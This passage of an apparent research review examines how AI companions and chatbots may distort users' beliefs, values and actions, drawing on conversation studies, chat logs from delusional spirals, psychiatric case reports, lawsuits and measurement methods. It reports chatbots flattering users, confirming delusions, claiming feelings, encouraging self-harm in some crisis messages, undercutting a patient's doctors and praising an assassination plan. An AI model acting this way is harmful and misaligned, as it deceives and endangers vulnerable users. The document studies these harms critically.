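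- **Beliefs.** The chatbot confirms doubtful claims or is certain about things it cannot know. "She definitely wants you" counts, but "she might be interested" does not.
- **Value judgments.** The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner deserves another chance.
- **Actions.** The user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages, and seems to follow its instructions or send its words unchanged.

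Self-image falls under the first two. The classifier labels it a claim about facts if Claude tells a user that he definitely has ADHD, and a value judgment if Claude tells him that he is a good person. In conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, but users' own identity and abilities also came up often.

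Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe". For example, letting a minor factual mistake pass is mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe. Opus 4.5 also rated four features of the user that the researchers expected to increase the risk. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

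| What the model rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment to the chatbot | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
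| Reliance on it for daily life | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating it as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Distorted actions have the lowest severe rate of the three distortions but the highest moderate rate, perhaps because many people ask Claude to write a difficult message but few rely on it for most of their decisions.

The rates also cover every use of Claude, and about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the potential for distortion was very rare. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion. That rate is a better guide to companion use than 1 in 1,300, although many of these conversations were probably one-off requests for advice.

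In conversations about beliefs, the chatbot enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected, with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "100%", much more often than it invented facts, which was rare. In most of these cases the potential for distortion grew during the conversation as users built on each confirmation, which resembles the feedback loop in the model by Chandra and colleagues. In conversations about values and actions, that potential more often remained stable, and users kept asking for verdicts or scripts.

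Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these answers and usually accept them. That fairly describes someone who wants help with a text message, but it is less convincing for a frightened user who keeps asking "am I crazy?" and is told each time that people really are following her. The replies could still exploit her fear even though she asked for them.

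### How accurate the rates are

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven measures. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as that person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. But one level makes a big difference, since a mild potential for distorted beliefs is more than 20 times as common as a severe one.

Small errors also matter more when counting something rare. The rate of 1 in 1,300 amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first filter. If the model had wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the conversations that passed as severe, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations is too small to rule this out. The filter also removed about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe on at least one measure, which pushes the estimates down.

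Even a correct rating doesn't prove harm. If Claude tells a woman with full confidence that her partner is abusive, the confidence is unjustified, but the statement may be true. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some of these cases they had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. They had typically sent a message that Claude had written and then regretted it, and some wrote, "It wasn't me."

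The researchers think these figures are probably minimums, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. However, they had only a handful of real examples to check these classifiers against, so some of the cases may be false alarms.

### Attachment, approval and the trend

The more attached, reliant or vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had the potential for distortion. Where that potential was at least moderate, signs of actual harm were also more common, and these signs were most strongly linked to attachment and to treating Claude as an authority. We would expect this pattern if attachment made people easier to influence.

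But the same model rated attachment and distortion from the same text. A message like "you know me better than anyone, so tell me what to do" could raise several ratings at once. Long conversations also give every sign more chances to appear. And the study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became attached before becoming easier to influence.

Users can rate Claude's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. In a separate sample of about 560,000 rated conversations, 80% of ratings were positive. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated above average in all three categories. Ratings were below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone who believes something false has no reason to complain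 about it, so approval ratings are especially poor at detecting this harm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, the kind of program that developers use to steer training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit distorting replies from a chatbot. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest didn't much change how common distorting replies were. Training with this reward model therefore might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't reliably fix it.

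Among the rated conversations, the share with a moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between October 2024 and November 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within those topics. Signs of vulnerability increased too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or they may have had fewer simple errors to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. The trend doesn't necessarily mean that Claude got worse, since Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

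### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Unlike the Claude study, OpenAI's study with the MIT Media Lab followed individual users. Alongside the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day.

Heavy users showed more emotional signs on every classifier. But among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

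Over up to three months, signs of emotional involvement mostly stayed level or became less frequent, though they increased for some people. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy use generally makes people more emotionally involved, because the researchers selected people on days of unusually heavy use, so some decline was likely anyway. They also couldn't tell whether an increase came from the chatbot or from something in the user's life, such as a breakup.

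OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of all users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which are percentages of conversations rather than users.

Small percentages become large numbers at this scale. The Decoder applied OpenAI's rates to the roughly 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week at the time. For psychosis or mania, the calculation is

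800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

The same calculation gives 1.2 million people for emotional attachment. But the true numbers could be quite different, because OpenAI has to allow some false alarms for its system to find rare cases. Suppose that 400,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania and the system found 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, that would add about 240,000 people. The total would still be 560,000, but more than two in five of the people flagged would be false alarms, and the system would have missed 80,000 real cases. With other error rates, 560,000 could be an underestimate.

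Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and some people who have them will use ChatGPT. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly figure either, since many of the same people may appear every week.

Researchers have more recent data but have not yet produced newer rates from them. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study their own questions using samples of about 250,000 conversations. Their early findings cover how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves. In early results from one group at Oxford, users were more positive when Claude was warmer, but warmth was not linked to reliance or delusion.

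### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Company-wide statistics give little information about the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, according to the users or their families. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists had already written about several of the 19. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

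The team read samples of the logs, drew up a list of 28 behaviours and had a language model search every message for them. Several kinds of chatbot behaviour recurred:

- It flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of its messages. In 37.5% it told them that they or their ideas had great significance, for example that an idea could become worth billions.
- In 18 of the 19 logs, it claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious.
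- It returned affection. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within three messages, and also to imply that it was conscious.
- It handled crises inconsistently. After 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, it discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10%.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar stage. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may encourage excessive use, but people who are enjoying a conversation may be more likely both to say something romantic and to keep talking.

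The 70% figure needs some care because it includes replies that only summarise what the user said, as many polite assistants do. The language model's judgments matched the researchers' own 78% of the time on average, but matched hardly more often than chance on whether the chatbot had overstated its abilities. The researchers checked every message about suicide or violence themselves.

Because the study included only people who had been harmed, we can't tell from the logs how common delusional spirals are or which behaviours cause them. GPT-4o may have flattered thousands of other users just as often without any of them becoming delusional. Comparing the logs with those users' conversations would show which behaviours are more common in spirals than in other conversations.

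Mehta and colleagues analyzed the order of messages in the same 19 logs. They found that when the chatbot sent delusional messages, it tended to send more of them later. The user had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on the user lasted longer. These are statistical patterns, so they don't prove that a user would have let an idea go if the chatbot had dropped it.

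### Life outside the chat

A chat log contains only what someone chose to type. A man who tells Claude he has nobody else to talk to may have dinner with his brother every Sunday, or may not have spoken to anyone for a month. A woman who asks for a message ending her marriage may send it, delete it or show it to a friend who talks her out of it. She may also use another chatbot that gives her the opposite advice.

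Logs also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who already suspects his neighbours of spying might have found encouragement on an internet forum, or he might have mentioned his suspicions to his doctor and received treatment. The chatbot would have made little difference in the first case and a large difference in the second, but the conversations could look identical.

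The records show how often chatbots tell people that they are gifted, chosen or mistreated, but not what those people believe about themselves a month later. It is even harder to detect whether users become easier to manipulate. Researchers could check whether the same user challenges the chatbot's answers less in the sixth month than in the first, but none of these studies did. Even if they had found a decline, the user might have learned which questions the chatbot answers well and so had less reason to challenge it.

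## Case reports, lawsuits and interviews

Doctors and courts can find out things that a chat log leaves out, such as earlier illness, drug use and lack of sleep. They can also establish the order of events, which sometimes rules out a chatbot as the original cause. Interviews add users' own explanations of how they have changed. None of this evidence can show how common an effect is.

### What doctors mean by "AI psychosis"

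Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can involve hallucinations or delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence. "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" for delusions that emerge alongside chatbot use, which is often intense. Patients receive ordinary diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder.

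Psychosis could appear alongside chatbot use for several reasons. A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or strengthen a delusion that had already begun. It might only be the subject of the delusion, as the radio is for other patients. Or, because millions of people use chatbots, the person may have become ill for unrelated reasons while using one.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. According to Live Science, the chatbot told her during a night of conversation that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". The conversation looks like a trigger, but she had several risk factors, and an outside psychiatrist thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

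Illness can also come before heavy use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. His parents reported only later, during treatment, that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. The judge, Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, set out what had happened that year:

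1. In early 2021, Chail planned to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family.
2. Around April, by his own account, he began to believe that he was a Sith Lord, a type of villain in *Star Wars*.
3. On 9 November, he bought the crossbow.
4. On 2 December, he joined Replika and created a companion called Sarai. Three days later he told it that he was an assassin, and asked whether it still loved him and thought he was a good person.
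5. On 13 December, he asked Sarai whether he was mad, delusional or insecure. It said it did not think so.
6. On 17 December, he told it that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Five days later it reassured him that he could act sooner than planned.

According to press reports of the hearings, Sarai said it was "impressed" that he was an assassin and called him different from the others (VICE). When he described his purpose, it answered, "That's very wise" (Fortune, 2023).

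Chail made his plan before he joined Replika, so the app could not have given it to him. The same is true of his Sith identity, if his own dates are right. Sarai affirmed a view of himself that he already held. Hilliard found that the idea of killing the Queen was not a product of mental illness and that Chail's psychosis began in September at the earliest, so it may have started before or after he joined Replika.

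The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought he had, and that being lonely, depressed and suicidal had made him particularly vulnerable to apparent encouragement from the chatbot, Sarai. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought he had not, but that Sarai's support might have strengthened his intentions. Both thought Sarai may have reinforced the plan, though neither could know what he would have done without it. The judge accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and that he believed he was talking to an angel through the app, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital.

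Sarai may also have helped to stop Chail. On 11 December, it had told him that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up, and the judge accepted that account. Sarai's encouraging replies may have mattered less than the fact that it told no one else about his plan. Chail wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and a friend who had heard the same plan could have called the police.

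### A manic episode with a full transcript

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms at an event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o). His partner and a friend then took him to hospital. He later gave his doctors a transcript.

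One man's conversation with ChatGPT began with questions about mushrooms and moved on to leaving his job for a music career. He then claimed extraordinary insight and asked whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But it also told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment" and helped him plan how to publicise his revelations.

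When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. It thus treated his question as evidence that he was well. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that others could mistake a spiritual awakening for a crisis. This gave him a reason to discount whatever the doctors said, since he could see their concern as a misunderstanding.

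He refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, and said ChatGPT's advice had influenced him, though he might have refused it anyway. Doctors detained him and banned ChatGPT as part of his care plan. His delusions weakened over two weeks, but he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping normally and receiving therapy, so the improvement doesn't show that the ban helped. Weeks later, after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, he again declined olanzapine against medical advice. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took at the event are a more likely cause of his illness than the chatbot.

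The patient's account comes close to describing acquired susceptibility. He trusted AI because he had used it for years at home and at work and found it reliable. As the conversation went on, he became attached to the AI and began ignoring his family, friends and doctors. But he wrote this after recovering, and mania can make people overconfident and dismissive of advice, so his account isn't enough to separate the effect of the attachment from that of the illness.

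### A 13-year-old who lost sleep

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after she had gone a week without sleep. She was hearing voices and had delusions of grandeur. Her parents had found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

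Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of treatment at home. She had a depressive episode about two months after she first became ill, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder and had previously experienced anxiety and suicidal thoughts. She also probably had a viral infection and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

The girl later said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot, which was "like a replacement friend". Lost sleep can contribute to mania, so the conversations might have harmed her even if every reply had been accurate. But mania also keeps people awake, so some of the late nights may have been a symptom. Message timestamps could help show whether her sleep or her beliefs changed first.

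### What hospital records add

Two research teams have searched large sets of psychiatric records instead of describing single cases. A Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients, according to Fortune (2026). PsyPost reports that the team found mentions of chatbots in 181 notes on 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of those patients. The most common harm was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* also lists suicidal thoughts and eating disorders among the common problems.

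In the United States, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at one medical centre. They found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. The researchers then judged what part the chatbot had played:

| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: strengthened existing symptoms | 18 |
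| Object: became the subject of a delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst: set off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Co-author: developed a harmful story with the user | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

These results suggest that chatbots worsen existing symptoms more often than they start new ones. But the researchers worked from doctors' notes, which may not record who first suggested an idea. That could explain why they found no co-authors, although the transcript from Shah and Morrin seems to fit that description well.

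Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had psychosis but used chatbots harmlessly. Early psychosis may therefore be a particularly risky time to use a chatbot, though doctors may also ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital.

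The 28 patients make up 0.013% of everyone in the records, including many people without psychosis, so the rate among psychotic patients must be higher. Doctors who never ask about chatbots will also miss cases. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's weekly estimate for psychosis and mania. But the hospital figure covers harm recorded over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers signs of illness in a single week, so even a perfect match would mean little.

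### What the lawsuits allege

The judge in Chail's case heard six days of psychiatric evidence before reaching his conclusions. A civil complaint gives only one side's account, and its claims remain allegations until a court tests them or the company admits them.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot and that the product was defective. Character.AI argued that free-speech law protected its chatbot's replies. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the replies as protected speech. When deciding whether to dismiss a case this early, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot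 had caused Setzer's death. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test the evidence.

According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 similarly allege that ChatGPT caused severe psychological harm, including psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. In an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, it could still have caused harm. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots usually discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help, but they sometimes encouraged or assisted self-harm.

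Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuits could provide useful evidence if they bring complete conversations and internal company documents into the open.

### Users who feel surer of themselves

Many people who talk to companions say they are good for their self-image. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used companions for four months to five years. One had become more confident and more eager for company, but could not say whether this came from the chatbot's constant affirmation or from working through personal problems with it. Another said that explaining their feelings about identity and ethics to a companion had sharpened their views.

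These users may have changed partly because they had to put their thoughts into words, which keeping a diary could also help them do. Osler warns of "narrative deference", in which users accept a chatbot's version of their life story. This differs from working out what one believes by explaining it, but an interview may not reveal which happened.

Some people also needed their companion less over time. One used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after realising that they could do this alone. Another stopped relying on chatbot personas to process feelings. Others started with simple tasks, such as finding a recipe, and came to use their companion regularly for emotional support.

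In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in close relationships with chatbots. Five valued having somewhere to talk without judgment, three mentioned self-development, three managing emotions and three processing trauma. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, for example autistic. AI had helped two participants to identify this about themselves and three to understand it. If they were right, their self-image had become more accurate, and a person who understands why parties exhaust her may judge herself less harshly. But a chatbot can't make a diagnosis, and one that agrees too readily could leave a user wrongly believing they are neurodivergent.

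One participant said their companion's influence led them to leave a religion, a much larger change than any measured in the experiments on self-image. The participant had written instructions for the companion's personality and said it had expressed fears of disappearing. Their husband had once asked them to end the relationship with it. This suggests a strong attachment, but it doesn't show manipulation. The companion might have offered good arguments, or been the first listener with whom the participant could safely discuss doubts. To distinguish these possibilities from manipulation, we would need the conversations and some record of what the participant believed beforehand.

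Both studies recruited mainly through online communities for companion users, where people who quit after a bad experience are probably scarce. Clinical reports have the opposite bias, because someone whose confidence has grown has no reason to see a psychiatrist about it. We therefore can't determine whether benefits or harms are more common by counting the accounts of each.

### Teenagers and the characters they play

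In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots. A language model had classified the posts as likely to be by teenagers. The researchers did not interview the writers or confirm their ages, and they paraphrased the posts to protect privacy.

Some posts describe roleplay as a way to explore identity. One user found it less awkward to try different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and came to realise that the gender assigned to them at birth did not fit. Another practised romantic conversations and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Trying something in private first could help considerably for a teenager who expects ridicule.

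Others changed in ways they had not intended. One noticed that the characters they often played were affecting how they behaved and how they saw their own personality. Another was starting to resemble their own characters more than they were comfortable with. Namvarpour and colleagues call this "identity bleed". It differs from self-concept alignment because these users were becoming more like the characters they played, not like the chatbot.

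Snyder and Swann's noise experiment suggests that behaviour may carry over when people take it as a sign of who they are. A teenager who plays a ruthless queen every night may begin to treat the queen's ruthlessness as their own, particularly if the chatbot praises them for it. But teenagers also try out identities in school plays, video games and friendships, and many of these changes fade. A post written during such a phase can't show whether the change lasted.

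## How to measure effects on vulnerable users

To tell whether a companion has changed someone, researchers need to take the same measurement before and after, and it must be able to detect the change they are worried about. Several standard questionnaires would miss some of the most serious changes, and some would score them as improvements.

### What the questionnaires ask

In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness, social networks and wellbeing with short questionnaires that predate today's chatbots. They adapted their question about separation distress from research on human relationships. The table also includes a well-known scale of self-concept clarity, meaning how clear and consistent a person's self-image is.

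| Measure | Sample question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Concept Clarity Scale | "My beliefs about myself often conflict with one another" | 12 statements, 1 to 5 points each; disagreeing with this one earns more points |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short version | "I lack companionship" | 8 statements, from 1 (never) to 4 (often); total 8 to 32 |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, short version | How many relatives the person hears from at least once a month | 6 questions, from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); a total below 12 suggests isolation |
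| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 5 statements about the past two weeks, from 0 (never) to 5 (always); the total times 4 gives a score out of 100, and 50 or less suggests poor wellbeing |
| Separation distress | Whether the person is sad that the week's chats with the AI are over | 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) |

A high self-concept clarity score means people are sure who they are, whether or not they are right. If a chatbot convinces a man that he is a prophet, his score may well rise. The WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire has a similar weakness. People in a manic episode often feel cheerful and full of energy, so they could score high a few days before they are hospitalized.

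The loneliness scale also includes a statement about whether people can find companionship when they want it. A woman who counts her chatbot as company may agree, and so appear less lonely, even if she hasn't seen a friend for a month. The Lubben scale is more likely to detect her isolation because it counts relatives and friends, but its categories are broad, so someone who used to hear from eight friends a month and now hears from five gets the same score as before.

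### Dependence scales and the choice to say goodbye

Scales for dependence on AI are newer and less settled. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers either adapt scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, or write their own. Some of these scales may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. For example, a programmer with a deadline and a widower who talks to his companion every evening might both report feeling uneasy when their chatbot is unavailable.

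Time spent with the chatbot does not distinguish casual users from dependent ones. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment for one person and a central way of managing emotions for another. Questions about loss of control are more informative. A scale described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* includes items about trying and failing to cut back, though someone who has never tried could be just as dependent.

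Researchers can also gauge attachment by observing what people do. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave immediately. Those who chose to say goodbye had an average separation distress of 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who left, so the choice probably reflects attachment to some extent. But it is a single yes-or-no choice, and someone who left because they find goodbyes too painful would be counted as unattached.

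### Changes that users do not notice

People can only report changes they notice. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 72% of those who discussed personal topics said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves, although the group's average ratings had shifted.

However, the claim in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) that users underestimate their emotional engagement with AI goes too far. It is based on a comparison between the 92.9% who showed companionship behaviour in their chat logs and the 11.8% who acknowledged using AI for companionship. Both figures come from Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, but the lower one counts people whose main reason for using chatbots was companionship, while the higher one counts people with any donated chat that involved companionship. Someone who mostly plays fantasy games with a chatbot, and once told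 it about a bad day, could be counted only in the higher figure without having misjudged their emotional engagement.

Self-reports are probably least reliable for delusions, because people who are convinced of something false don't see it as a symptom. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study had a "Report Harm" button during every conversation and used it only for technical problems, which is some evidence that the conversations did not cause sudden distress. But a participant who was pleased because the AI had wrongly convinced him he was a genius would have had no reason to press it.

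A person's standards can also change between surveys. If a chatbot raises a user's standard for feeling understood, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspect, she may rate her husband lower even though his behavior hasn't changed. Researchers could ask a friend or relative to answer some of the same questions about her. This would help detect new beliefs or a change in sleep, but it is hardest to arrange for isolated users.

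### Whether "attachment" and "addiction" are the right concepts

These scales can measure less than their names imply. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026).

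In attachment theory, a bond has four functions: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and is upset by separation. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress directly. They also asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which came close to measuring whether people turned to it when distressed. They did not ask whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to do things elsewhere. One user interviewed by Eom and Renner had become more eager for company, which might be a sign of that confidence.

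Separation distress can be strong. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of what happens when companions change or disappear, includes a study of a Replika forum whose members described grief and "losing a lifeline" after the app wiped their companions. But people can also grieve for something, such as a home, that didn't serve all four functions of attachment for them.

Addiction also has stricter criteria than heavy use. Dolan lists losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities and continuing despite real harm. A participant in Kirk's trial who liked the chatbot a little less each week but felt sadder about losing it would not meet any of these criteria on that evidence alone. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* warns against treating a high dependence score as evidence of addiction or harm. Others find the addiction framework useful, and *Chatbot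 relational dependence and psychosis risk* applies it to users whose intense chatbot use may contribute to psychosis.

The review by Impram's team covers only 12 studies and makes no claim to be exhaustive, and the team had to reconstruct its selection of studies because the original search records were lost. The review therefore can't rule out that some users are addicted. Its most useful advice is to measure each function or symptom separately. A companion could make its users easier to manipulate whether or not they are labelled addicted, since even someone who talks to it twice a week could follow its bad advice.

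### How an average can hide serious harm

Suppose a chatbot lowers wellbeing by one standard deviation in 5% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is about the smallest drop that Kirk and colleagues could rule out for emotional health. If the chatbot also raises wellbeing by the same amount in another 5%, the average does not change.

One remedy is to count how many people in each group get worse by a set amount, such as 10 points on the WHO-5. A comparison group is essential, because many people's scores fall that far for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The difference between the groups then gives the number needed to harm, which is the number of people who must use the chatbot for one more person to be affected:

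number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the chatbot − risk without it)

Kirk and colleagues calculated this for the pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They reported an odds ratio of 1.28, meaning that the odds of this pattern were 28% higher with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones. To turn this into a number of people, we also need to know how common the pattern is without the exposure. With an illustrative figure of 21%, the calculation is:

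1. A risk of 21% equals odds of 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or 0.266.
2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340.
3. Odds of 0.340 equal a risk of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or about 25.4%.
4. The risk has risen by 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

If the outcome were rarer, affecting 1% of people without the exposure, the same odds ratio would mean only one extra case for about every 360 people exposed.

The estimate of one extra case per 23 people is also uncertain. Its p-value of 0.025 is from a test for an increase only, and implies a plausible range from about one extra case per 11 people to almost none. The trial estimated a larger increase for people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, the combination most like using a companion. They had one extra case per 11 people compared with those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding chatbot.

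### Why trials miss rare harms

Counting individuals doesn't help if the trial is too small to include anyone who is harmed. Suppose that a month with a chatbot triggers psychosis in 1 in 10,000 users who would otherwise have stayed well. If all 2,000 participants in a trial used the chatbot, we would expect 0.2 cases, and the chance of seeing even one would be

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If half of them were in a comparison group without a chatbot, the chance would be about 10%. A single case would prove little anyway, because people also develop psychosis without chatbots.

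A trial in which no one is harmed is not very reassuring. When none of *n* people is harmed, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For 2,000 users this is 1 in 667, which is 15 times a risk of 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 10,000 people would develop psychosis during a month-long trial anyway and the chatbot doubled that risk, the trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet among 100 million users, a harm to 1 in 10,000 would affect 10,000 people.

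### Studying the people most at risk

A trial could be much smaller if it recruited people at high risk. If the harm affected 1 in 100 people with a history of psychosis, a trial in which 2,000 of them used the chatbot would have about 20 cases. But researchers can't ethically give people something they expect to make some of them psychotic, and someone who is already manic may be unable to give informed consent. Trials therefore usually exclude the people most at risk, who can still use the same chatbots at home, unmonitored and with no evidence that applies to them.

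A supervised trial that reduces exposure avoids much of this problem. Doctors could recruit patients who already use a companion heavily, offer a randomly chosen half of them help to cut down, and monitor everyone. Zhao and colleagues used a similar design when they paused people's use of ChatGPT, though not with psychiatric patients. The grief of the Replika users suggests that losing a companion suddenly could do harm, so the reduction would have to be gradual. Such a trial would measure the effect of stopping, which may not be the reverse of the effect of starting, because a delusion may persist after the conversations end.

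For the rarest harms, a register of adverse events would be more practical. Medicines regulators already collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. A register for chatbots could record which one the person used, how much they slept, what drugs they took and when symptoms began, details that matter in the published cases. Researchers could use it to spot a cluster of cases after a new model's release. But reports also rise after news coverage, and researchers can't calculate the risk without knowing how many people use a chatbot and how many cases go unreported.

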